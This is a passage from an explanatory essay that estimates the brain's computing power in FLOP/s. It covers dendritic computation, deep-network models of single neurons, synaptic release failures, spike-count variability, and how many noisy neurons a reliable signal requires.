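Simple models look more promising where the task is known. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives generate the rhythms that move its muscles, and single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models reproduce these rhythms well. Very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties give nearly the same rhythm, so a replacement need not copy any one combination exactly. A locust neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions seems to use its dendrites and cell body to compute logarithms, a multiplication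 and an addition, which a computer could do directly. But Eve Marder, an expert on the crab circuit, pointed out that its biological details also help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models cannot do. The circuits that researchers have modeled successfully may also be easier to model than others.

### What dendrites add

Dendrites process inputs as well as carrying them to the cell body. Neuroscientists call this processing dendritic computation, and point neuron models leave it out. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can have a combined effect larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and some branches contain channels that let them fire local spikes. A spike from the cell body can also travel back into the dendrites and interact with new input there.

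Much of the evidence comes from tissue slices, and some effects appear only with particular input patterns. Recordings suggest that dendrites are also very active in living animals. Moore and colleagues (2017), cited by Carlsmith, found that dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often during exploration. They suggested that dendritic spikes might dominate the energy use of neural tissue. Since energy is scarce in the brain, this would be a reason to think the spikes do something useful, but it wouldn't show how much arithmetic is involved.

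Dario Amodei, a technical adviser on Carlsmith's study, proposed a limit on the extra computation dendrites might require. He suggested that many kinds of dendritic computation amount to adding up some of the inputs and applying a non-linearity, meaning any function whose output isn't proportional to its input. Dendrites form a tree in which every junction merges at least two branches, so a tree with 1,000 inputs can have at most 999 junctions. The number of non-linearities therefore can't greatly exceed the number of inputs, though it could in a network where everything connects to everything.

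Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per non-linearity:

- A point neuron takes 1,000 FLOPs to add its inputs and 10 for one non-linearity, or 1,010 in all.
- A neuron with ten dendritic subunits takes 10 × (100 + 10) FLOPs in the dendrites and another 10 + 10 at the cell body, or 1,120 in all.

The ten subunits increase the computation required by only 11%. With *k* subunits the total is 1,010 + 11*k*, so even one subunit per input would multiply it by no more than about twelve. Several experts liked this kind of argument, but Shaul Druckmann, who studies neuron models, was sceptical.

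The argument has a weak point, which Carlsmith identifies. It compares the cost of dendrites with the cost of processing all 1,000 inputs, but at an average of one spike per second only one of those inputs is active in any given millisecond. A program that computes only the inputs that receive a spike needs 1 FLOP for the addition and 10 for the cell body's non-linearity, or 11 FLOPs per millisecond. If it has to compute every subunit at every step as well, the cost becomes 11 + 11*k*. For the reference brain:

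| Subunits per neuron | FLOPs per millisecond | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 1.1e15 |
| 10 | 121 | 1.2e16 |
| 100 | 1,111 | 1.1e17 |

Simulating a neuron as a hundred subunits takes a hundred times as much computation if the program updates every subunit at each time step. The subunits would add little computation if the program could update only those that receive new input, since in most milliseconds only one does. But voltages in the dendrites keep changing after a spike, so how often the program can skip a subunit depends on how much error is acceptable. Experts whom Carlsmith consulted generally expected a small number of subunits to be enough, and one recalled an estimate of about five.

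### A deep network in place of one cell

The 2e21 in the first table comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020), a study of how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. The network had to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the rat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Each dendritic segment in the simulation has 12 ion channels. The team sent random spikes to excitatory and inhibitory synapses all over the dendritic tree. At its highest, the input was equivalent to one spike per second at each of 8,000 excitatory synapses and four spikes per second at each of 2,000 inhibitory synapses. The simulated cell fired about once a second on average.

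The networks received the same input spikes and had to predict, for every millisecond, whether the cell would fire and the voltage in its cell body. The team first tried imitating an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough. The pyramidal cell was much harder to imitate. A thorough search through ordinary fully connected networks found none that fitted it well. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same set of filters to a sliding window of recent input, did fit well, but it needed seven layers with 128 channels each.

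This network accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage on new data. Its AUC for spikes was 0.9911, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike above one without a spike 99% of the time. But the cell is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so even a score this high allows many false alarms. At the threshold the team used, the network wrongly flagged 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two for every real spike. Some of these may be near misses, since a spike predicted one millisecond late counts as a false alarm.

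**The cell was hard to imitate mostly because of its NMDA receptors.** Excitatory synapses in the simulation have two types of receptor. AMPA receptors respond the same way whatever the local voltage, and their current fades within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors pass more current when the surrounding dendrite is already at a raised voltage, and their current lasts for tens of milliseconds. The effect of a spike at an NMDA receptor therefore depends on what neighbouring synapses have recently received. When the team removed the NMDA receptors and increased the input to keep the cell firing at a similar rate, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units did just as well, with an AUC of 0.9913 and 95.0% of the variance explained. One hidden unit still wasn't enough, so other mechanisms also contribute. A single branch with nine NMDA synapses, taken from a simulated mouse neuron, needed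 only four hidden units.

Carlsmith worked out how much computation the seven-layer network needs. The network has 1,278 inputs, and its first layer has 128 channels. Each channel multiplies 35 time steps of every input by its weights, so the layer takes 5.7 million multiplications per millisecond. The other six layers take 3.4 million in total. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the network needs about 2e10 FLOP/s. Running one for every neuron in the brain would take about 5,000 Fugaku supercomputers.

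ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the brain research centre where the team worked, reports that simulating one cortical neuron took about 600 to 900 artificial point neurons. The network's seven layers of 128 units total 896, but each unit has thousands of weighted inputs to process every millisecond. Counting each unit as one of Izhikevich's model neurons would give about 12,000 FLOPs per millisecond, less than a thousandth of what the network uses.

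### A smaller network for the same cell

Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound on the cell's complexity, because training may have missed a smaller network that works as well and they tried only two kinds of network. They released their data so that others could look for a better one.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of a single neuron that borrows some structure from biology. Each input leaves a trace that fades over a few milliseconds. A small network with one hidden layer combines the traces, and the result updates a set of memory units that fade at different speeds. The model feeds these memory units back in at the next step, so it can carry information forward without rereading a long window of past input. A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses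 as if they sat on the same branch.

Both versions reach the same standard as the seven-layer network, an AUC of 0.991, with far fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The last column below is a rough conversion that assumes each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond:

| Model | Parameters | AUC for spikes | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
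| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2e21 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5e19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 1e19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | over 0.991 | 1.6e18 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1e18 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6e17 |

The estimate falls by a factor of about 2,000, although the simulated cell is the same. Most of the 2e21 therefore came from the type of network Beniaguev and colleagues used, so that figure is a poor basis for a brain estimate. The smallest adequate model takes only about four times as much arithmetic as an integrate-and-fire neuron that processes the same inputs every millisecond. The tree argument predicts this kind of modest increase.

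Even 1.1e18 may be too high, because the running-total shortcut for synaptic time courses works here too, with one total per branch. Most of the remaining computation is in the small network. In the smallest model, this network connects 45 branches and 15 memory units to 30 hidden units, and connects those hidden units back to the 15 memory units. These connections require 2,250 multiplications per neuron per millisecond, or about 4.5e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is still more than Carlsmith's high-end figure of 1e17 for firing decisions, because the model recomputes everything every millisecond.

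Spieler and colleagues also confirmed that a point neuron cannot easily reproduce the cell's behaviour. Their model needed between 10 and 20 memory units, and its predictions became much worse without the hidden layer. The integrate-and-fire model did badly, though perhaps partly because training had left its voltage permanently below the firing threshold. Branch-ELM uses fewer parameters, but this depends on knowing which synapses are neighbours, and shuffling the inputs made its predictions worse.

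### Imitating a simulation

All of these networks imitate simulated neurons rather than living cells, and Druckmann did not think it obvious that such simulations capture everything a neuron does. A real neuron's input-output function could be more complicated than the simulated one, or simpler in the ways that matter.

Some evidence suggests that human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that deep networks of a given size predict the spikes of simulated human cells from layers 2 and 3 less accurately than those of simulated rat cells. It attributes the difference to the human cells' larger, more complex dendrites and to NMDA receptors whose current rises more steeply with voltage. An estimate of the brain's computing power based on rat cells might therefore be too low. But the comparison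 again uses convolutional networks, which used far more arithmetic than necessary to imitate the rat's layer 5 cell, so it is better evidence of which cells are harder to imitate than of how many FLOPs they need.

A neuron's response to random input could also be complicated without the brain using that complexity. Carlsmith notes that predicting a hurricane may require a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest testing this directly by teaching a real layer 5 neuron something a seven-layer network can learn, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for a high estimate, though Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) gave a simulated layer 5 cell an easier problem. They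 trained it to sort up to 2,000 input patterns into two classes with the perceptron rule, a learning method designed for point neurons. Training the cell on the kind of task a point neuron can do doesn't show that it can do what a deep network does.

Carlsmith gave the original result limited weight in 2020, partly because it was new and unpublished. It has since appeared in a journal as *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). He was also cautious because he suspected that a more thorough search would find a smaller network, and later work has found much smaller ones.

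### Computation inside the cell

Fitch argues that even a model with realistic dendrites leaves out much of what a neuron computes. He considers each neuron a computer roughly as powerful as a whole artificial neural network of the 1990s. The Branch-ELM results are compatible with that comparison, since a network with a few thousand parameters is small by modern standards. But Fitch also counts the cell's signalling proteins as part of the neuron's computation, along with the machinery that switches genes on and off, which he describes as a set of interacting logic gates.

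Some of his case concerns memory rather than operations. He points out that if each of 1,600 gene-controlling proteins is either present or absent, there are 2 to the power of 1,600 possible combinations, far more than the brain's 1e14 synapses. This compares the number of states the proteins can be in with the number of synapses. The proteins would hold only 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is less than the 1 to 10 kilobytes he allows for one neuron's synapses. He also gives a larger count of about 1e5 stretches of DNA that regulate genes, which would hold at most about 12 kilobytes if each were an independent switch.

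Gene regulation is slow, which limits what it can add to a FLOP/s estimate. Fitch himself says that a model of millisecond signalling can treat the state of a cell's genes as fixed. Updating all 1e5 regulatory sites in each of 1e11 neurons once a minute would take about 1.7e14 updates per second, close to the reference brain's 1e14 synaptic events. Proteins work faster, and Bhalla (2014), cited by Carlsmith, suggests about 1e6 chemical "computations per second" in each neuron, or 1e17 for the whole brain. At one FLOP each, these would equal Carlsmith's high-end budget for firing decisions. But a chemical computation has no agreed value in FLOPs, and much of this chemistry keeps the cell alive whatever the brain is doing.

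The cell's internal processes are most likely to matter to performance through their role in learning. Fitch cites a 2023 review by Kastellakis and colleagues for evidence that the changes NMDA receptors trigger at one synapse also strongly affect neighbouring synapses on the same dendrite. Researchers once thought these changes stayed within a single synapse. A model of this would have to track what has happened on each branch as well as at each synapse and in the cell body. With 45 branches per neuron, as in the smallest Branch-ELM, and one variable per branch, the reference brain needs 4.5e12 such variables. Updating them every millisecond at one FLOP each would take 4.5e15 FLOP/s, but updating them only when a spike arrives would take about 1e14 FLOP/s.

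## Unreliable synapses and variable spikes

Counts by synapse and by neuron assume that each of these parts does some work that a computer would have to replace. A common argument against both counts is that the parts are too noisy to do it alone:

1. A single synapse or cortical neuron responds differently each time it receives the same input.
2. Behaviour is reliable all the same.
3. The signals behind behaviour must therefore be averages over many neurons.
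4. The unit of computation is therefore the group, not the neuron or the synapse.

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, trace the third step to Edgar Adrian's 1926 work and list later versions, including one by Michael Shadlen and William Newsome from 1994. If the whole argument holds, an estimate can leave out most of the detail that makes the other counts so large.

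The second step is only partly true. People hardly ever misread a familiar word, but their answers vary when a task is hard. *Philosophy of the Spike* (Brette, 2015) cites studies that trace some of this variation to what the subject has recently been shown. How reliable the brain's signals have to be depends on the task.

### Release failures

The first step is easiest to defend for synapses. At a synapse with a release probability of 0.1, nine in ten spikes have no effect on the receiving cell.

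Two neurons can share several synapses, however. Suppose they share *n*, and each releases transmitter with probability *p*, independently of the others. The number that release after a spike then follows a binomial distribution with mean *np* and variance *np*(1 − *p*). The chance that at least one of them releases is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and the coefficient of variation of the response is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)).

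One can also calculate how much the receiving cell could learn about the sender's spikes. Suppose the sender fires at random once per second on average, so the chance of a spike in any millisecond is *q* = 0.001, and the receiver registers the millisecond of each release. If each spike causes a release with probability *P*, the information per millisecond is *H*(*qP*) − *qH*(*P*), where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*). A connection that never failed would transmit 11.4 bits per second.

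| Release probability | Synapses shared | Spikes that get through | Coefficient of variation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 41% | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 65% | 0.95 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 97% | 0.45 | 10.9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 90% | 0.33 | 9.9 |

If five synapses connect two neurons and each fails half the time, together they still pass on 97% of the spikes and nearly all of the information, so a single pair of neurons can carry the signal reliably without a group. *Reliable synaptic connections between pairs of excitatory layer 4 neurones* (Feldmeyer, Egger and colleagues, 1999) describes such connections, recorded in slices of young rat cortex. Brette also cites an experiment in which Nawrot and colleagues used light to stimulate the neurons that feed a cortical cell, and the cell responded reliably. Connections between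 neurons in the upper layers of the cortex are weaker and fail more often, so whether a group is needed depends on the circuit.

Redundancy of this kind would only modestly lower an estimate based on counting synapses. If every connection in the reference brain consisted of five synapses, its 1e14 synapses would form 2e13 connections. At one addition per event, the estimate would fall from 1e14 to 2e13 FLOP/s, and the model would still include individual neurons.

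A cortical neuron receives input from thousands of synapses. In *Impact of synaptic unreliability on the information transmitted by spiking neurons*, Zador (1998) examined how synaptic failures affect the neuron's output. In his model, a population of independent, unreliable synapses drives an integrate-and-fire neuron. He calculated the mutual information between the synaptic input and the output spikes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. He varied the reliability of the synapses and the number of synapses that each incoming axon makes on the neuron.

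The information changed smoothly with both, with no sudden switch from an unreliable to a reliable regime. When the exact timing of spikes carried the signal, extra synapses from the same axon could make up for release failures. When only the number of spikes in a fairly long window counted, making the synapses more reliable reduced the information, a result Zador calls seemingly paradoxical. So in this model, release failures don't force the brain to ignore single spikes.

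### Variable spike counts

For neurons, the usual measure of unreliability is the Fano factor. An experimenter presents the same stimulus many times, counts the spikes in a fixed window on each trial, and calculates

*Fano factor = variance of the spike count / mean spike count*

If spikes occur randomly and independently at a steady rate (a Poisson process), the variance of the spike count equals its mean, so the Fano factor is 1. For a neuron that averages ten spikes per trial, the standard deviation is then about 3.2. If it fires 13 spikes on one trial, an observer can't tell from that count alone whether the stimulus has changed.

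Neurons in the cortex often vary this much or more. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* (Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues, 2026) reports Fano factors well above 1 in the visual cortex of awake, resting mice. Brette notes that responses are much more reproducible in the retina and in parts of the auditory brainstem.

On this evidence, the variation could come from the synapses, from activity elsewhere in the network, or from the neuron's own mechanism for firing spikes. Mainen and Sejnowski tested the firing mechanism by itself. In slices of rat cortex, they blocked the main excitatory and inhibitory receptors to silence input from other cells. Then, in each of ten neurons, they injected the same current directly into the cell body up to 25 times.

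With a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the number of spikes hardly changed from trial to trial, but their timing drifted. The first spike came at almost the same moment on every trial, with a standard deviation of 0.62 milliseconds. Small differences in the intervals between spikes then added up, and by the last spike the standard deviation was 31 milliseconds.

Mainen and Sejnowski then added rapid random fluctuations to the current, to imitate the combined effect of many synapses, and replayed the same fluctuations on each trial. The spikes now stayed aligned across trials throughout the stimulus. Each of the ten cells, in its most reliable set of trials, fired nearly all its spikes in clusters with a standard deviation below one millisecond. The spike counts had a coefficient of variation of 0.052, which corresponds to a Fano factor of about 0.03 to 0.06 at the 14 to 24 spikes per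 second in these trials.

This is probably because a steady current keeps the voltage near the threshold, where a little noise can greatly change when the neuron fires, while a sharp rise pushes the voltage straight across. The typical rise before a spike was about what ten excitatory inputs arriving within 10 milliseconds would produce. Spike timing was less precise when the fluctuations were slower.

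Schneidman, Freedman and Segev (1998) reproduced the contrast between steady and fluctuating currents in a Hodgkin-Huxley model whose ion channels open and close at random. The standard model, which has no randomness, did not reproduce it. The small remaining noise in the firing mechanism could therefore come from ion channels. Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) compared slices with living animals and found evidence that the mechanism isn't noisy in living animals either.

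The experiment is limited because it bypassed the synapses. Mainen and Sejnowski expected synaptic noise to make spike timing less precise in a working brain, and said that their result does not prove the brain uses precise timing. But the result does weaken the first step of the argument, because a cortical neuron is quite reliable when its input is the same each time. Most of the variation in a living brain must therefore come from the input.

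### Noise or unmeasured input?

An experimenter can show an animal the same picture twice, but can't return its brain to the same state. Brette argues that much of the apparent noise reflects changes in brain state. He cites work by Schölvinck and colleagues in the visual cortex, and by Michael Deweese and Zador in the auditory cortex. In both areas, the activity of neighbouring neurons accounted for a large part of a neuron's variation from trial to trial. This shared variation can't be random noise arising separately in each cell. It might reflect attention, memory, or an expectation of what comes next.

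The stimulus can also vary without the experimenter noticing. Mice feel objects by moving their whiskers, so each touch is slightly different. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from the cortical layer that receives touch signals while mice used their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came within a few milliseconds of a touch. Responses to touch varied less than a Poisson process would, and often as little as is mathematically possible. (The minimum isn't always zero, because a neuron can't fire half a spike. If it averages 0.5 spikes per touch, the variance is at least 0.25, which gives a Fano factor of 0.5.)

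This result comes from an early stage of touch processing, where the stimulus largely determines how a neuron fires. Deeper in the cortex, experimenters know less about what a neuron is responding to. A high Fano factor there is weak evidence of unreliability, because they can't easily separate noise from a signal they have failed to measure.

Neurons can look random when their spikes are precisely coordinated. Suppose two neurons have the same effect on the cells they connect to, and the task requires exactly one spike from the pair. Whichever neuron is slightly closer to its threshold fires, and its spike keeps the other from firing. Recorded alone, each neuron seems to fire at random on half the trials, but the pair always produces one spike in total. If the neurons fired independently with the same probability, the pair would produce no spikes on a quarter of the trials and two on another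 quarter.

*Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a larger model built on this principle. Its output neurons follow deterministic rules, but their spike trains resemble independent Poisson processes, with Fano factors of about 1.4 and correlations between neurons of no more than 0.001. The group carries the signal reliably, as the argument's third step claims, but it does so because the neurons coordinate their spikes, not because their errors average out. Someone who recorded a few of the neurons and modelled each as a random source with the right average rate would lose this coordination, and the total would no longer be exact.

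### The effect of one extra spike

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London and colleagues (2010) offer a better argument for noise, because it doesn't depend on repeating a stimulus. They recorded from the barrel cortex of living rats, which processes touch from the whiskers, and estimated that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. With 1,000 targets, as in the reference brain, about one target in 36 would fire an extra spike. They also recorded from single neurons and the surrounding network at the same time, and detected a rise in the network's firing after a single spike.

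If each of these extra spikes has effects of its own, two copies of a brain that differ by one spike will soon have very different patterns of activity. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by roughly 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. To compute reliably with exact spike times, the cortex would need inputs large and fast enough to stand out against that variation. The team found that such inputs were very rare and concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which the number of spikes in a time window carries the signal.

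Brette replies that sensitivity to small disturbances is chaos, which is different from randomness. Weather is chaotic, and nobody can forecast it more than about two weeks ahead, but a sharp fall in air pressure is often followed by rain. Replacing each day's weather with a random draw from the long-run averages would destroy that relationship. Similarly, relationships between spikes could recur even if nobody could predict exactly when the spikes would occur. Most timing theories rely on when neurons fire relative to one another, so they don't need each neuron to fire at the same times whenever a stimulus is repeated.

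This answers the claim that unpredictable spikes must be interchangeable. It is a weaker response to the evidence of voltage noise, because variation of a few millivolts would also disturb the relative timing of two neurons' spikes unless a large, sudden input drove both neurons.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the spreading effects of a few spikes carry any information. They used patterned light to add about one to seven spikes to a single neuron in the upper layers of a mouse's visual cortex, and recorded 100 to 300 nearby neurons by imaging calcium, which rises when a neuron fires. They stimulated 54 target neurons in six mice, about 100 to 150 times each. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other neurons fired more, and fewer than 1% fired less. The response grew roughly as the number of added spikes to the power 0.28, so seven spikes had only about 1.7 times the effect of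 one.

In seven of the experiments, the team stimulated up to ten different neurons in turn and trained classifiers to identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the others. The classifiers were right about 60% of the time, compared with 10 to 25% by chance. The information was spread widely, since the team had to remove between 10% and 70% of the most informative neurons, depending on the experiment, before accuracy fell to chance. The network stayed as variable as before throughout.

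A disturbance that starts in one cell can therefore leave a readable trace in a highly variable network for at least about a tenth of a second. This counts against treating the differences caused by one neuron's spikes as pure noise. It doesn't show that the brain reads the trace, since the classifiers learned from many labelled trials. It also doesn't favour spike timing over firing rate, because the classifiers used spike counts.

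### Rate codes and timing codes

The third step of the argument usually assumes a rate code. Brette points out that a firing rate is always an average over time, several neurons or repeated trials. The brain can't wait for repeated trials, and averaging over time is slow. If spikes follow a Poisson process, estimating a rate to within 10% takes about 100 spikes, and a neuron in the reference brain takes 100 seconds to fire that many. People recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, and in that time such a neuron has a 90% chance of not firing at all. If rates are the signal and firing is this sparse, the brain therefore has to combine the spikes of many neurons to produce rapid behaviour. The number needed depends largely on whether the neurons' errors are correlated.

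That part of the argument looks sound, but it depends on the rate code. Neurons don't necessarily use a rate code just because their firing rates follow a stimulus. The rates of many neurons in the visual cortex depend on the angle of a bar in front of the eye, but Brette notes that the oxygen level in the blood there does too, and blood oxygen isn't considered the brain's unit of computation. He proposes asking instead whether a model that contains only rates could predict what the neurons do next.

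Recombining trials shows the difference. Suppose two neurons always fire together, at moments that change from trial to trial, and a third responds only when their spikes coincide. If we pair the first neuron's spikes from one trial with the second neuron's spikes from another, both firing rates stay the same, but the spikes no longer coincide and the third neuron stops responding.

A rate model might still work if each neuron received so many independent inputs that single coincidences hardly mattered. Brette doubts that this condition holds widely. If the inputs averaged out to a smooth total, the neuron would need strong internal noise to fire irregularly, and Mainen and Sejnowski found very little. If chance fluctuations in the inputs trigger the spikes instead, rates alone can predict the output only if the inputs are independent. But neurons that respond to one another's fluctuations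 don't stay independent for long, especially in the loops common in the cortex. His theoretical argument shows that rate models rest on assumptions that need testing, but not how large their errors would be.

In some circuits spike timing clearly matters. Animals locate a sound from one side by using the delay between its arrival at the near ear and the far ear, which is less than a millisecond. The neurons that compare the two ears therefore have to preserve timing at that scale. For most of the cortex the question is still open. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns*, from 2021, calls the choice between spike counts and spike times a matter of debate, and reports that precise spike patterns can carry information that spike counts don't in the parts of the cortex that first receive sensory signals.

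### Unreliable parts can still be necessary

Even if the first three steps are right and the brain's signals are averages over many neurons, the fourth step doesn't follow, because single neurons can affect behaviour, as single transistors did in the majority-vote adder. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites an experiment by Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht in which rodents could detect electrical stimulation of a single neuron in the barrel cortex. The neuron had to fire a rapid burst, so the experiment doesn't show that animals notice single spikes.

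Noise may also be part of how the brain computes. Maass and Natschlaeger, in *A model for Fast Analog Computation Based on Unreliable Synapses*, analysed networks in which the activity of a pool of neurons represents a continuous quantity. They suggest that unreliable release is useful in such networks. Random release could also help a network try different responses while learning, or sample several interpretations of an ambiguous scene. It may save energy too, because *Enhancement of information transmission efficiency by synaptic failures* (2004) shows that failures can raise the information transmitted per release.

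If the randomness is useful, a computer has to imitate it. If drawing a random number takes 10 FLOPs, which is a guess, drawing one for each of the reference brain's 1e14 synaptic events per second would take 1e15 FLOP/s. That is ten times the simplest synapse count, but 10 FLOPs per event is well below Carlsmith's upper allowance of 100.

If the randomness does nothing useful for the computation, the model can use each synapse's average effect instead. It then needs no random numbers, but it still has to include every synapse, because each has its own weight. The reference brain therefore still needs 1e14 additions per second. Reducing its 1e11 neurons to 1e9 groups of 100 would require evidence that the neurons in each group are similar enough for one signal to replace all of theirs. Noisiness isn't evidence of this, since two equally noisy neurons can carry different signals.

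## How many neurons make a reliable signal

If the brain averages over noisy neurons, the number required depends on how precise the signal must be, how quickly the brain needs it and how correlated the neurons' errors are. Reasonable assumptions often lead to a few hundred neurons, which is one argument for treating the ensemble as the unit of computation. Equally reasonable assumptions lead to a dozen neurons or to tens of thousands.

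### Counting spikes

Under a rate code with Poisson spikes, a count that averages *N* spikes has a standard deviation of √*N*. Its relative error is 1/√*N*, so a precision of 10% takes 100 spikes. If each neuron fires *r* spikes per second, a pool of *n* neurons produces *nrT* spikes in *T* seconds. As long as the neurons are independent, the number needed for a relative error *e* is

*n = 1 / (e² r T)*

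In 50 milliseconds, a neuron firing ten times a second produces half a spike on average, so a precision of 10% takes 200 neurons. At the reference brain's one spike per second, it takes 2,000. The required precision has an even larger effect, because it enters the formula squared:

| Relative error in 50 ms | Spikes needed | Neurons at 10 spikes per second | Neurons at 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|
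| 30% | 11 | 22 | 222 |
| 10% | 100 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

Many decisions don't require a precise firing rate. Suppose the brain only has to tell whether neurons are firing at 10 or 20 spikes per second. With 12 neurons, counting spikes over 50 milliseconds gives the right answer about 84% of the time, and with 48 neurons about 98%.

More reliable neurons would not shrink the pool much. For neurons with a Fano factor *F*, the formula becomes *n* = *F*/(*e*²*rT*). At ten spikes per second, a neuron averages half a spike per window, so its Fano factor is at least 0.5, and a pool of independent neurons can shrink only from 200 to 100. At one spike per second, the minimum is 0.95, and the pool can shrink only from 2,000 to 1,900. The large numbers therefore come mainly from low firing rates, and they would remain even if Mainen and Sejnowski are right that the neuron's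 firing mechanism is quite reliable. The pool can be smaller if its neurons coordinate their spikes.

Pooling also helps in practice. *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* cites evidence that small ensembles in the rat's touch cortex are seven times better than single neurons at identifying which whisker an experimenter has stimulated.

### Correlated errors

If neurons tend to err in the same direction, averaging removes less of the noise. Suppose every neuron in a pool has the same variance σ² and every pair has the same noise correlation ρ. The variance of the pool's average is then

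*σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n*

For independent neurons it would be σ²/*n*. Dividing σ² by the pool's actual variance gives the effective number of neurons, which is how many independent neurons would be equally reliable:

*n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

However large the pool becomes, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ. It reaches 90% of that ceiling when *n* = 9(1 − ρ)/ρ.

| Noise correlation | Effective number, pool of 100 | Effective number, pool of 1,000 | Ceiling | Neurons for 90% of the ceiling |
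|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 | 81 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 | 891 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 | 8,991 |

If the correlation between neurons is 0.1, a hundred of them give a signal as reliable as about nine independent neurons would, and adding another 900 is equivalent to adding less than one independent neuron. If the correlation is 0.03, a pool of 291 neurons is equivalent to 90% of the maximum number of independent neurons that a pool of any size could match, which also supports an estimate of "a few hundred".

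The spike count gives the number of neurons needed for a certain precision, while the correlation formula gives the number beyond which extra neurons hardly help. If the correlation is too high, no pool can reach that precision in the time available. For example, a precision of 10% in 50 milliseconds takes 200 independent neurons firing at ten spikes per second, but if the correlation is above 0.005, no pool is equivalent to that many. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited pool is equivalent to only ten independent neurons, which fire five spikes between them in 50 milliseconds, so the error is about 45%. To reach 10%, the brain would have to count spikes for a second, assuming that the correlation stays the same over the longer window.

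Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) found a similar limit when they simulated ensembles with the variability and correlations seen in cortical neurons. The ensemble average still had much of a single neuron's variability over time, which limited how accurately it could follow a changing signal.

Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome argued in 1994 that correlations between neurons could limit the benefit of pooling their signals. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues discuss the assumptions behind this kind of result in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (2021). In the theoretical populations where information quickly saturates, neurons differ only in which stimuli they prefer, and those with similar preferences have more strongly correlated noise. Real neurons differ in more ways, and with enough variety the same pattern of correlations need not limit information.

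The formula for the effective number applies only to a plain average of neurons that respond in the same way. Suppose 50 neurons fire more when an object moves left, 50 fire more when it moves right, and every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1. A cell that averages all 100 gets no information about direction, but subtracting the second group from the first recovers the direction and cancels the noise that both groups share. The 100 neurons are then equivalent to 100/(1 − 0.1), or about 111, independent ones. With the same correlation, they would be equivalent to only about nine if they all preferred the same direction.

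A neuron that doesn't respond to the stimulus can still make the signal more reliable. If its noise has a 0.9 correlation with the noise of a neuron that does respond, subtracting the right fraction of the unresponsive neuron's activity makes the signal about five times as informative. Averaging neurons with similar preferences and discarding the rest would lose this benefit, so the average correlation alone doesn't determine how many neurons a pool needs or which ones belong in it.

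### Errors that look like a different stimulus

Subtraction cannot remove every kind of shared noise. Suppose that noise in the eye sometimes makes a bar at 45° produce exactly the signals that a bar at 46° normally would. Every neuron in the visual cortex then responds as it would to a bar at 46°, so no way of combining their responses can reveal the mistake.

Ruben Moreno-Bote and colleagues described such information-limiting correlations in 2014. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, give the result in terms of Fisher information, which measures how precisely the best linear combination of the neurons' responses can estimate a stimulus. For an unbiased estimate, it is one divided by the variance of the error. If the neurons would have information *I₀* without the shared error, and that error has variance ε,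 they actually have

*I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)*

which never exceeds 1/ε.

Suppose an estimate from one neuron has an error with a standard deviation of 10° from that neuron's own noise, and another with a standard deviation of 1° inherited from the eye. The best estimate from *n* neurons then has a variance of 100/*n* + 1 square degrees. Its standard deviation is 1.4° with 100 neurons and 1.05° with 900, and it stays above 1° however many neurons are used.

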